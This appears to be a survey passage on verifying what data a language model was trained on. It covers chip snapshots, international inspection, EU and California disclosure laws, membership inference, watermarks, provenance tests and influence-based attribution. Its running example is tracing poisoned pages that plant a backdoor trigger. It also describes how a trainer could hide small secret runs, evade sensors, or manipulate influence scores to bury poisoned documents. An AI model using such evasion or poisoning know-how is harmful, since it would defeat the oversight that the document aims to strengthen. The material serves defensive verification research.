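For each saved snapshot, the trainer would give the inspectors a hash of the transcript that explains it. They would then check together, without exposing the data, that the training described in the transcript produces those weights. They would also need to establish that no other valid transcript does. Shavit treats this as a new variant of the proof-of-learning problem, and research on data forging shows how hard it is to solve.

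The chips themselves record snapshots of the weights during training, so an invented training history would have to match snapshots that the trainer can't change. Ordinary replay doesn't give a verifier this check.

The logs could also reveal a run that the trainer never declared, because its snapshots would match none of the transcripts. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly used 1,000 of them for an extra run. If every chip in the run saved at least one snapshot, inspecting 300 random chips would find one with probability

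1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

If the secret run used only eight chips, the chance would be about 2.4 percent. Eight chips can be enough to fine-tune a model on poisoned documents, so a scheme that reliably finds large secret runs could easily miss one this small.

The sample also has to come from a complete list of the company's chips. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onward so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to locate them all. Shavit accepts that secret training runs below a certain size could therefore go unnoticed.

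### Replay as part of an international agreement

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how rival governments could check each other's large AI projects. Their working paper for the research organization RAND draws on earlier proposals and 18 expert interviews. In their account, inspectors checking declared work need to confirm that the models came from the stated data and code, and that these have the required properties. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors have to account for the use of every known data center and make sure there are no hidden ones.

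Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence:

| Source | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
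| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computing and compare it with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

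Inspectors would use replay alongside the sensors, repeating parts of the declared work on a small computer cluster that both sides have physically secured. Neither government would then have to send its data or weights to a machine that the other controls. The replay would show whether the declared work is genuine, and the inspectors would calculate how much computing all the declared work should have taken. If the meters at the data center indicate more, the declaration omits some of the work.

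This comparison can find undeclared runs only if they are larger than the measurement error. An error of 1 percent in a data center with 10,000 chips would hide the work of 100 chips. Training OPEN-1B took 48 GPUs about a month, so two runs of that size could go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Adding a few poisoned pages to a declared run would take almost no extra computing, so inspectors would have to replay the right steps to find them.

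Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade methods that use chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. One open problem is detecting data and code designed to deceive a partial replay. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation, and a person who saw poisoned documents go into the training data could report them even if there were only a few.

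### What disclosure laws require

The public can't inspect data centers, and developers have little reason to allow it. Most of the information the public has now is what the law requires developers to publish.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the European Commission. This duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can now demand documents and information from a developer and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving false information in reply to a formal request.

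California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026. It must include a high-level summary of the datasets, covering their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also state when the data was collected and whether they used synthetic data.

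Neither law requires a developer to prove that its disclosure is true. A developer can comply without publishing a hash of the dataset, keeping a transcript that someone could replay, or letting an independent auditor compare the summary with the training run. The Commission could use its powers to ask for training records, but these provisions give no such right to a publisher or customer who doubts a summary.

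Compliance in Europe was poor before enforcement began. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in March 2026 that they had found no published summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). Some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, which Blankvoort and colleagues considered far less than the law requires. Their article is an opinion piece about their own research, and they want strict enforcement.

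Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five summaries they found. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed, and the other four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM. Swiss AI's summary for Apertus received top marks throughout. They conclude that large companies could easily do the same, since small teams of researchers and open-source developers had managed it.

These grades measure how well the developers filled in the summaries, not whether the summaries match the data the models were trained on. Even a truthful summary describes a dataset only in broad terms, so a developer could describe its web data accurately and still have trained on a hundred poisoned pages without knowing it.

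## Tests on the finished model: showing that data was used

Publishers and customers rarely see a training transcript, but they can often query the model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether particular data was in a finished model's training set. At best, it can show that the trainer used data they claim to have left out, but it can't confirm a whole dataset.

### What a low loss can mean

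Most membership tests start from the model's loss on a document. The tester feeds the document to the model and records the probability p that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. If the four tokens of a short phrase had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss would be about 1.04. Training on a document usually lowers the model's loss on it, so a low loss may be a sign that the document was in the training data.

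A low loss may also mean that the text is easy to predict. A model can have a low loss on a routine legal notice that it never trained on, because it trained on thousands of similar notices, and a high loss on an unusual poem that it did train on. Testers therefore adjust the loss. One method divides it by the compressed size of the text, to allow for repetition. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens that the model predicted worst, since text from the training set should contain fewer tokens with a very low predicted probability. Testers can also subtract the loss under a reference model that did not train on the document.

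*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes two further difficulties. A huge training set dilutes the signal from a document that the model saw only a few times. And because so much text is repeated, a document the trainer left out may share long passages with one the trainer used.

### Why an outsider can't calculate the risk of a false accusation

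Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that these tests can't serve as proof. Anyone who accuses a trainer has to know the false positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag a document x if the trainer hadn't used it:

FPR = Pr(test flags x | training data excluded x)

To estimate the test's false positive rate, the tester would take the trainer's full dataset, remove x, retrain the model many times, and count how often the test still flagged x. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the dataset or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to retrain a large model. Zhang and colleagues consider three common substitutes for this procedure and reject all of them.

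The simplest substitute is to run the test on documents published after training ended. The model can't have been trained on these, but they also differ from older documents in other ways, such as the events they mention. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier work in which simple classifiers that made no use of the model beat the best reported membership tests on several public benchmarks. The classifiers could only have been detecting differences between the two sets of documents.

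A tester can reduce these differences by comparing documents from just before and just after the end of data collection, such as scientific papers from neighboring months. This doesn't help with older documents, and the official cutoff date may be wrong. The trainer may also have last copied the website that hosts the documents a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the documents from just before the cutoff were in the training set.

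An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it. In reply, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data would include the name in reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. Similarly, a model that trained only on security researchers' reports about the poisoned documents might recognize the rare phrase.

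Researchers can measure false positives properly on open models. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares data that a model had already seen at a certain point in its training with data that came later in the same run. Both come from the same source, so they shouldn't differ in date or style. But an error rate measured this way doesn't carry over to a company's private model.

### How well the tests work with the right comparison

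Banaei and colleagues set up the comparison that outsiders lack, between a model trained on certain documents and one trained without them. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had released its data, code and checkpoints. They repeated a late stage of its training, covering 50 billion tokens, with the same starting weights and data order, but replaced 0.135 percent of the tokens with documents of their own. The institute's original run served as the model trained without those documents.

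Banaei and colleagues matched the documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and how well the model already predicted the text. Most of the documents were scientific papers, Wikipedia pages or posts from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. Most of the chosen documents went in once, and some up to 32 times.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. The inserted document's tokens became about 2.2 percent more probable on average relative to its partner's, and the inserted document gained more in 85 percent of pairs. Training on a document therefore leaves a trace, but the gains varied so much between documents that the trace was rarely enough to identify a particular document as training data.

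In the table below, the ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted document scored higher than a randomly chosen left-out document, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of inserted documents that each test identified when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the left-out documents.

| Test | Ranking score | Inserted documents caught |
|---|---|---|
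| Loss alone | 51.9% | 1.4% |
| Min-K% alone | 52.7% | 1.3% |
| Best test without a reference model | 56.6% | 1.6% |
| Loss compared with the checkpoint from before this stage | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Loss compared with a run on the original data in another order | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| Loss compared with the original run | 76.7% | 3.8% |
| The same, adjusted for how noisy each document's score is | 77.8% | 8.8% |

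Suppose a tester checks 100,000 documents, and the trainer used 200 of them. A test that catches 3.8 percent of used documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 8 of the 200, along with about 998 that the trainer never used.

Tests on collections did much better because the noise averages out. With the original run as the reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With the earlier checkpoint as the reference, the same result required 87 pairs. Repeated documents were also easier to detect. For scientific papers, the share caught at a 1 percent false positive rate rose from 6 percent with one copy to 14 percent with two, 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs.

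A list of a hundred poisoned documents might therefore be long enough, but the tester also needs similar documents that the trainer is known not to have used. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, papers that were never inserted also became more probable, probably because the model had trained on similar papers. This gain was larger than the extra gain from being inserted. When they compared 13 of these unused papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Adding more papers wouldn't correct this, because the difference between papers and posts doesn't average out.

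Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official version of this process, which included example answers, preferences between answers, and two rounds of reinforcement learning. About 89 percent of the average effect remained, but the ranking score fell from 76.7 to 69.7 percent. Developers can't rely on this training to remove the evidence, at least in a model of this size.

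### Planting a random string

Zhang and colleagues recommend a test whose false positive rate the data's owner can calculate without training another model. Before publishing a page, the owner draws a string at random from a large set and hides it in the page, for example as invisible text that only a web crawler would read. Later, a tester measures the model's loss on every string in the set and ranks them. If there are N equally likely strings and the model never trained on the chosen one, the chance that it ranks among the top k is at most

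k/N

If the trainer didn't use the owner's data, the true string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first among 1,000 strings. This holds even if the model happens to favor some strings, because only one can come first and the owner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing it.

This works only if the draw was random and could not have influenced the model in any other way, so the string should carry no information that anyone would want to repeat elsewhere. The owner could publish a salted hash of the string in advance to show that it didn't pick the string after seeing the ranking. The owner also has to report every attempt, because someone who planted strings on 100 pages and reported only the best result would have about a 9.5 percent chance of finding a string ranked first by luck.

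The model also has to memorize the string, which may take several copies. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) tested this on BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, using cryptographic hashes that happened to be in its training data. A 128-character hash that occurred 12 times could stand out from random strings by ten standard deviations.

Nobody is likely to have planted such a string in the poisoned documents to help a verifier. But if the attacker's trigger phrase looks random, a tester could rank it against other strings of the same form, as the BLOOM study did with hashes. This test would assume that the attacker drew the phrase at random and that the model hadn't learned it from a report about the attack.

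### Watermarked text

A trainer may be able to filter out random-looking strings. A watermark spreads the signal through ordinary sentences instead. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on watermarked text leaves detectable traces in it.

In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026), the data's owner paraphrases its documents with a language model before publishing them. At each position, a secret key and the two preceding tokens split the vocabulary in half, and the paraphrasing model favors tokens from one half. A model trained on the paraphrased text may pick up the same preference. To test a model, the tester feeds it the watermarked text, counts how often its top prediction falls in the favored half, and repeats the count with a million random keys. If the model was not trained on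 the watermarked text, the true key has a 20 in a million chance of ranking 20th or higher.

In experiments that trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on about 10.5 billion tokens, this test failed to detect about half a million watermarked tokens that the model saw once. The signal became clear after 8 or 16 repetitions, but only when training started from random weights. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) reports greater sensitivity with another paraphrasing method. After 5 billion tokens of further training, its test detected every dataset tried, although each made up less than 0.001 percent of the training text.

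Ordinary loss-based tests on unmarked copies of the same documents were almost perfect in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments. But the testers had access to similar unused documents or reference models, and the tests' false positive rate can't be calculated. In the larger experiments with the watermark test, one of the two keys tended to score higher than the other even on models that had not been trained on watermarked text. An owner with such a key could wrongly accuse a trainer, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest testing keys on other models first.

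### Getting the text back out

A tester can also try to make the model write out the document. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance that a model produces a long passage exactly by luck as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" provides no evidence, because hardly anything else would be plausible. But if each of 50 tokens had two equally plausible choices, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible continuations, and a tester who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the right one by luck. In practice, nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly.

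Testers have recovered entire books this way. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* found that the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorized most of several books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two complete copyrighted novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. That study tried only fourteen books, and its authors don't claim the results apply more widely.

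A short passage is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned it from a quotation on another site or completed it without training on that exact text. Failure to extract a passage is even weaker evidence that the model was not trained on it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage with a zero measured chance of being copied exactly but about an 86 percent chance of being copied with up to five small changes.

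### Recognizing an undeclared starting model

If a trainer builds on an older model without saying so, an outsider may be able to recognize the older model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that language models remember recent training text better than earlier text. A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of old writing remain under the new.

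The tester needs at least part of the older model's training data, in the order it was used:

1. Take a random sample of sequences from that data.
2. Record how probable the model under suspicion finds each one.
3. Calculate the correlation between these probabilities and the sequences' positions in the older training run.

If the developer of the older model shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would score later sequences higher only by chance. With four sequences, its scores would match the training order exactly 1 time in 24. The test uses far more sequences because the real correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Among n sequences, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√n. For a million sequences that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten times larger than expected by chance.

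The result is an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show at least as strong a correlation. The order must be random, but it doesn't have to be secret. Subtracting the loss under an unrelated reference model reduced the amount of text needed about tenfold.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. They ran about 100,000 tokens of training text through each Pythia model and 5 million through each OLMo model. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the exceptions were small models that had become much worse at predicting text during fine-tuning. One OLMo model still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after being trained on 544 billion more tokens, though the test then needed 64 million tokens of text.

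The test also exposed an apparently false statement about training data. According to its documentation, a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the dataset with duplicates removed. The test instead matched the model to the training order of the original version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This check was possible because the developers had published both orders.

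When the tester has only text written by the suspected model, the simplest method counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the older model's training data, but this requires at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. A second method repeats the last part of the older model's training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the older model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. In tests of this method on OLMo 2 models, 640 tokens gave approximate median p-values of 0.006 for the 1-billion-weight version and 0.001 for the 7-billion-weight version, though p-values varied widely. In experiments on much smaller models, the second method stopped working after fairly modest fine-tuning.

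Developers who keep their data private may not want to reveal its order, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that they disclose only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia pages. A low p-value shows that the suspected model is connected to the older training run, but not necessarily that it started from the older model's weights, because a new model trained on the same data in the same published order might give a similar result. In the poisoned-documents example, the test could show that the released model descends from one known to have trained on the poison, even if the documents had left no detectable trace.

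### What a negative result is worth

*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) shows that people who place text on the web can cause both false positives and false negatives in membership tests. A test result is therefore reliable only if the tester can rule out such interference.

Even without interference, a positive result can be much more informative than a negative one. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a trainer used a page containing a planted string. The test detects the string half the time if the trainer used the page, and gives a false positive 1 time in 1,000 if the trainer didn't. A positive result raises the probability that the trainer used the page to 99.8 percent, while a negative one lowers it only to about 33 percent.

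The imbalance is even greater for a single ordinary document. In the OLMo 2 experiment, comparing the loss with the original run detected 3.8 percent of inserted documents at a 1 percent false positive rate. If the starting probability is again 50 percent, a negative result would lower it only to about 49 percent, so a regulator who got that result for one poisoned document would learn almost nothing about whether the developer used it.

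## Training-data attribution: tracing an output back to its sources

Training-data attribution is the search for the training documents responsible for a particular model output, whereas membership inference tests whether a particular document was used in training. Suppose a customer discovers that the released model misbehaves whenever a certain rare phrase appears. The developer has disclosed its training data, which runs to millions of pages, and investigators want to know which pages caused this behavior.

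### What counts as a cause

The usual definition is counterfactual. A document z contributed to an output if the output would have been different had the trainer left z out and kept everything else the same. Let f be the model's loss on the output. The effect of z is

Δ(z) = f(trained without z) − f(trained with z)

If Δ(z) is positive, leaving z out would have made the output less likely, so z helped to produce it.

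Measuring each document's effect on an output directly takes a new training run for every document, and the random choices in each run can hide the effect of a single document. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that any change in the output comes from changing the documents.

### The influence function

The influence function estimates Δ(z) without retraining. Let L be the average loss over n documents and ℓ the loss on z. Training ends at weights θ where the slope of L is zero. If z counts for slightly less, by an amount ε, training ends where

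∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓ(θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε = ∇ℓ, where H is the curvature matrix (the Hessian), which describes how quickly the slope of L changes as the weights move. The weights therefore shift by H⁻¹∇ℓ per unit of ε. Removing z completely means setting ε to 1/n, so

Δ(z) ≈ (1/n) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The document's gradient, ∇ℓ, gives the direction in which the weights would move if z were left out of training. The inverse curvature reduces this movement in directions that would sharply increase the loss on the other documents. The output's gradient, ∇f, converts the movement into a change in the output's loss.

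In a simple example, a model with one weight, w, predicts y as wx, and its error is half the squared difference between the two. It is trained on 100 examples with an average x² of 4, and training ends at w = 3. One example has x = 1 and y = 12, so the gradient of its error is (3 − 12) × 1 = −9. The curvature of the average error is the average x², or 4. Removing the example should change w by −9/(4 × 100), or −0.0225. Retraining without it gives w = 1188/399, a change of about −0.02256.

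For an output with x = 1 and y = 5, the gradient is 3 − 5 = −2, so the predicted change in its loss is (−2)(−9)/4/100 = 0.045. The true change is about 0.0454. Removing the example makes this output slightly less likely because the example had pulled the prediction up toward 5.

### Fitting the formula to a language model

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction from there. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downward.

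Researchers therefore replace H with an approximation that has no negative curvature, then add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it measures. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that in neural networks the result often fails to predict the effect of retraining. It is a good approximation of roughly how the trained model would respond if it were adjusted to fit the document less well while its weights and predictions stayed close to their current values.

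The size of H is another obstacle. For the 124-million-weight model described earlier, H would have about 15 quadrillion entries. K-FAC treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC improves the estimate by remeasuring the curvature along the main directions that K-FAC finds.

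In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions for the first time to language models with at least 810 million weights. They checked their estimates against Bae and colleagues' alternative quantity, not against the results of retraining.

Investigators who want to trace many outputs can reuse the documents' gradients, but storing them is the main difficulty because each gradient is as large as the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) gives a figure of 16 gigabytes per document for a model with 8 billion weights, so a million documents would need 16 petabytes. Heo, Rosser and Kim's method, introduced in that paper, keeps only the most informative directions of each gradient and stores little more than a plus or minus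 sign for each direction. This takes less than 16 kilobytes per document, or less than 16 gigabytes for a million. On GPT-2, the method predicted the results of retraining better than the other compression methods they tested. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, they compared its scores only with EK-FAC's, so those results don't show how well it would predict real retraining.

### How closely the predictions match retraining

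To test an attribution method, researchers remove random sets of training examples, retrain the model without each set, and compare the actual changes in loss with those the method predicted. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two. A score of 1 means the method ranked the removals correctly by their effect on loss, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backward through the training run, so it doesn't need the curvature matrix. It starts with the gradient of the output's loss with respect to the final weights. At each step it loads the saved state and the batch, calculates how much each example contributed through that step, and works out how the output depends on the weights one step earlier. The sum of an example's contributions is the exact rate at which the output changes as the example's weight in training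 changes.

Each output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this cost with a method called SPELL, which measures combinations of outputs in each pass and estimates the individual results from them. These are the scores after removing a random 1 percent of the examples:

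| Method | Model | Backward passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier approximations | ResNet-9 image classifier | – | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9 image classifier | one per output | 0.96 |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | one per output | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, run by Chen and colleagues | 92-million-weight language model, fine-tuned | 500 for 500 outputs | 0.995 |
| SPELL | the same language model | 100 for 500 outputs | 0.55 |
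| SPELL | the same language model | 50 for 500 outputs | 0.39 |

On Gemma-2B, the earlier approximations did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fall when more of the training data is left out, because the method assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as examples lose weight.

All the language-model results concern fine-tuning, not the much longer training that precedes it. If the same compute ratio held for OPEN-1B, tracing one output through its whole training run would take a single H100 between 11 and 19 years. MAGIC also needs the full transcript and a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Many standard procedures don't meet this second condition, though developers can often adjust them. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that whether the attributions are valid depends on the training recipe.

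### Predicting the effect of leaving out a group

Suppose a hundred similar poisoned pages teach a model a backdoor, but any fifty of them would have been enough. Leaving out one page changes nothing, so Δ is zero for every page, although leaving out all hundred would remove the backdoor. Most attribution methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, so if those scores match Δ, the total here is zero. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that adding scores can also overcount the effect of near-duplicates.

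*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to predict the effect of removing a group of documents without assuming that their individual effects add up. An influence function uses only the slope, the rate at which the output starts to change as documents lose weight. Gunn adds higher derivatives, which describe how that rate changes as the documents lose more weight and how documents interact. In the one-weight example, the slope alone predicts that w will fall by 0.0225. Including the second derivative gives 0.022556, which matches retraining to six decimal places.

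A dataset of n documents has n² second derivatives, far too many to store. Gunn's method instead repeats the training k times, each time varying all the documents' weights together in a random direction and recording the derivatives in that direction. Combining these records later gives an estimate for any chosen group. The trainer does the k runs only once, without knowing which group or output anyone will ask about.

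Gunn proves that for up to d removed documents, the error is at most

ε · α(4√d)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The function α measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the documents' weights. The extra computation and storage grow roughly as log(1/δ)/ε². With the constants in the proof, choosing ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 gives a k of about 83,000, so the trainer would have to repeat the training that many times and store at least as many models' worth of data. A much smaller k may work in practice, and Gunn's own experiment used 500.

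The bound is useful only if α is small enough, a condition that Gunn calls stability and assumes rather than proves. The evidence for it comes from microgpt, a tiny language model trained on a list of names. Gunn predicted what the model's loss on "max" would be after removing the 18 names containing the letter x from the training data. Estimates that used higher derivatives came closer to the retrained model's loss than an estimate from the slope alone. Gunn describes these experiments as extremely minimal and did not measure how α grows with the size of the model or dataset. If the condition held for large models, investigators could directly estimate how likely the bad output would have been without any of the suspected pages.

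### Whether the top-ranked documents are the right ones

An investigator may care more about finding the right pages near the top of the list than about predicting losses. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The sentences with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the pattern or fact. They also summarize earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, which found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

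To find the reason, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function. They did this so that they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that appeared in the top N places of the ranking.

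As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent for TRAK, a widely used influence method, and from 70 to 45 percent for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they have in common with a query, did well throughout because each made-up function had a distinctive name.

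Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the methods score tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the usual methods average them with all the rest. The usual training loss also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. If the model assigns a token probability p, the token's gradient is 1 − p times what it would be under an alternative loss, the negative log-odds, so a token predicted with 99 percent confidence gets a hundredth of that gradient.

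Switching to the alternative loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test with irrelevant documents, the share rose from 1 to 100 percent. The change could matter for backdoors, since a model that has learned a backdoor well will probably predict the trigger's usual continuation with confidence.

### Matching the text instead

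Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, take a different approach, searching trillions of training tokens for passages that also appear in the model's output. The search relies on a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of what follows it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Split the output into tokens.
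2. From the start of each word, use the index to find the longest continuation that occurs word for word in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends of each match so that it doesn't cut a word in half.
4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

For a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches included "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

A match shows that the words are in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to the moral judgments of a 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. About 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanations, and about 1 percent in its decisions. The matches could help explain the model's wording, but they explain little about its decisions.

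*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks an exact match into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

If investigators know the trigger phrase, they should probably start with a text search of the disclosed dataset, which takes far less computation than calculating gradients. Influence methods are more useful when investigators have only the bad output, or when the poisoned pages express the trigger in different words.

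### Finding poisoned examples

Attribution has worked well in small tests on fine-tuning data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 training examples so that a trigger changed the sentiment of the model's answers. They then used a triggered answer to rank the examples. Their method, RepT, which uses gradients of the model's internal representations, had a precision and an area under the precision-recall curve of nearly 100 percent, which means that it ranked almost all the poisoned examples above the clean ones. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

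The same accuracy would be much less useful in a large dataset. If a method ranks 0.1 percent of clean examples above the poisoned ones, investigators in this test would have to rule out about five clean examples first. In the 8.8-billion-token training set described earlier, which would fill about 17.6 million pages of 500 tokens each, they would have to rule out about 17,600 pages.

*Daunce* (2025) reports poisoned examples among the top results even for GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models whose weights are private. This evidence is a set of randomly chosen cases, not a recall rate. In a separate comparison with retraining, the method's linear datamodeling score was only 0.13. A method may therefore find some poisoned examples and still predict poorly the effect of removing them.

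### Unstable and manipulated scores

Influence scores can also be wrong when nobody is trying to deceive. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found them fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy depended on the network's depth and width, the training settings, and even the choice of test image. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies of language models in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

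Someone with a stake in an attribution result may try to change it. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) shows that contributors paid according to their data's influence can inflate their scores by altering the data to produce larger gradients. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) demonstrates attacks on influence scores used to price data and to make models fairer. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, manipulated memorization scores, a related measure, on image classifiers while having access only to the models' outputs.

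Paid contributors want high scores, while a trainer hiding poisoned documents would want those documents to score low. The trainer could also inflate the scores of harmless documents to push the poisoned ones down the list. Investigators can reduce the risk of manipulation by calculating the scores themselves and testing the highest-ranked documents. If they have the resources to repeat the fine-tuning without the suspected documents, they can see whether the backdoor disappears.

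### Documents missing from the list

Every method here ranks or searches only the documents it is given. If the developer left the poisoned pages out of the disclosed dataset, some other document will rank first, perhaps a harmless page that mentions the trigger phrase or one written in a similar style. The ranking would not show that the real source was missing. Without separate evidence of whether the dataset is complete, such as a replayed training record or a certificate written during training, investigators could spend weeks on the wrong pages.

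## What it takes to show that a flagged source was left out

To show that a flagged source wasn't used in training, the developer has to establish that the declared data doesn't contain it and that the network was trained on no other data.

Suppose security researchers publish a list of 250 poisoned documents, and a developer who wants to keep its dataset private says that it used none of them. A complete proof would have five parts:

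1. The researchers publish a hash of the list, so that both sides mean the same documents.
2. Before training, the developer publishes the Merkle root of its dataset.
3. For each document on the list, the developer proves that it isn't in the tree.
4. The developer shows that every training step, starting from random weights, used only data from the tree.
5. The verifier checks that the run ended at the released weights.

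The list of flagged sources can appear years after the training, because only the dataset's root has to come first. This helps when nobody notices poisoned data until the model is in use.

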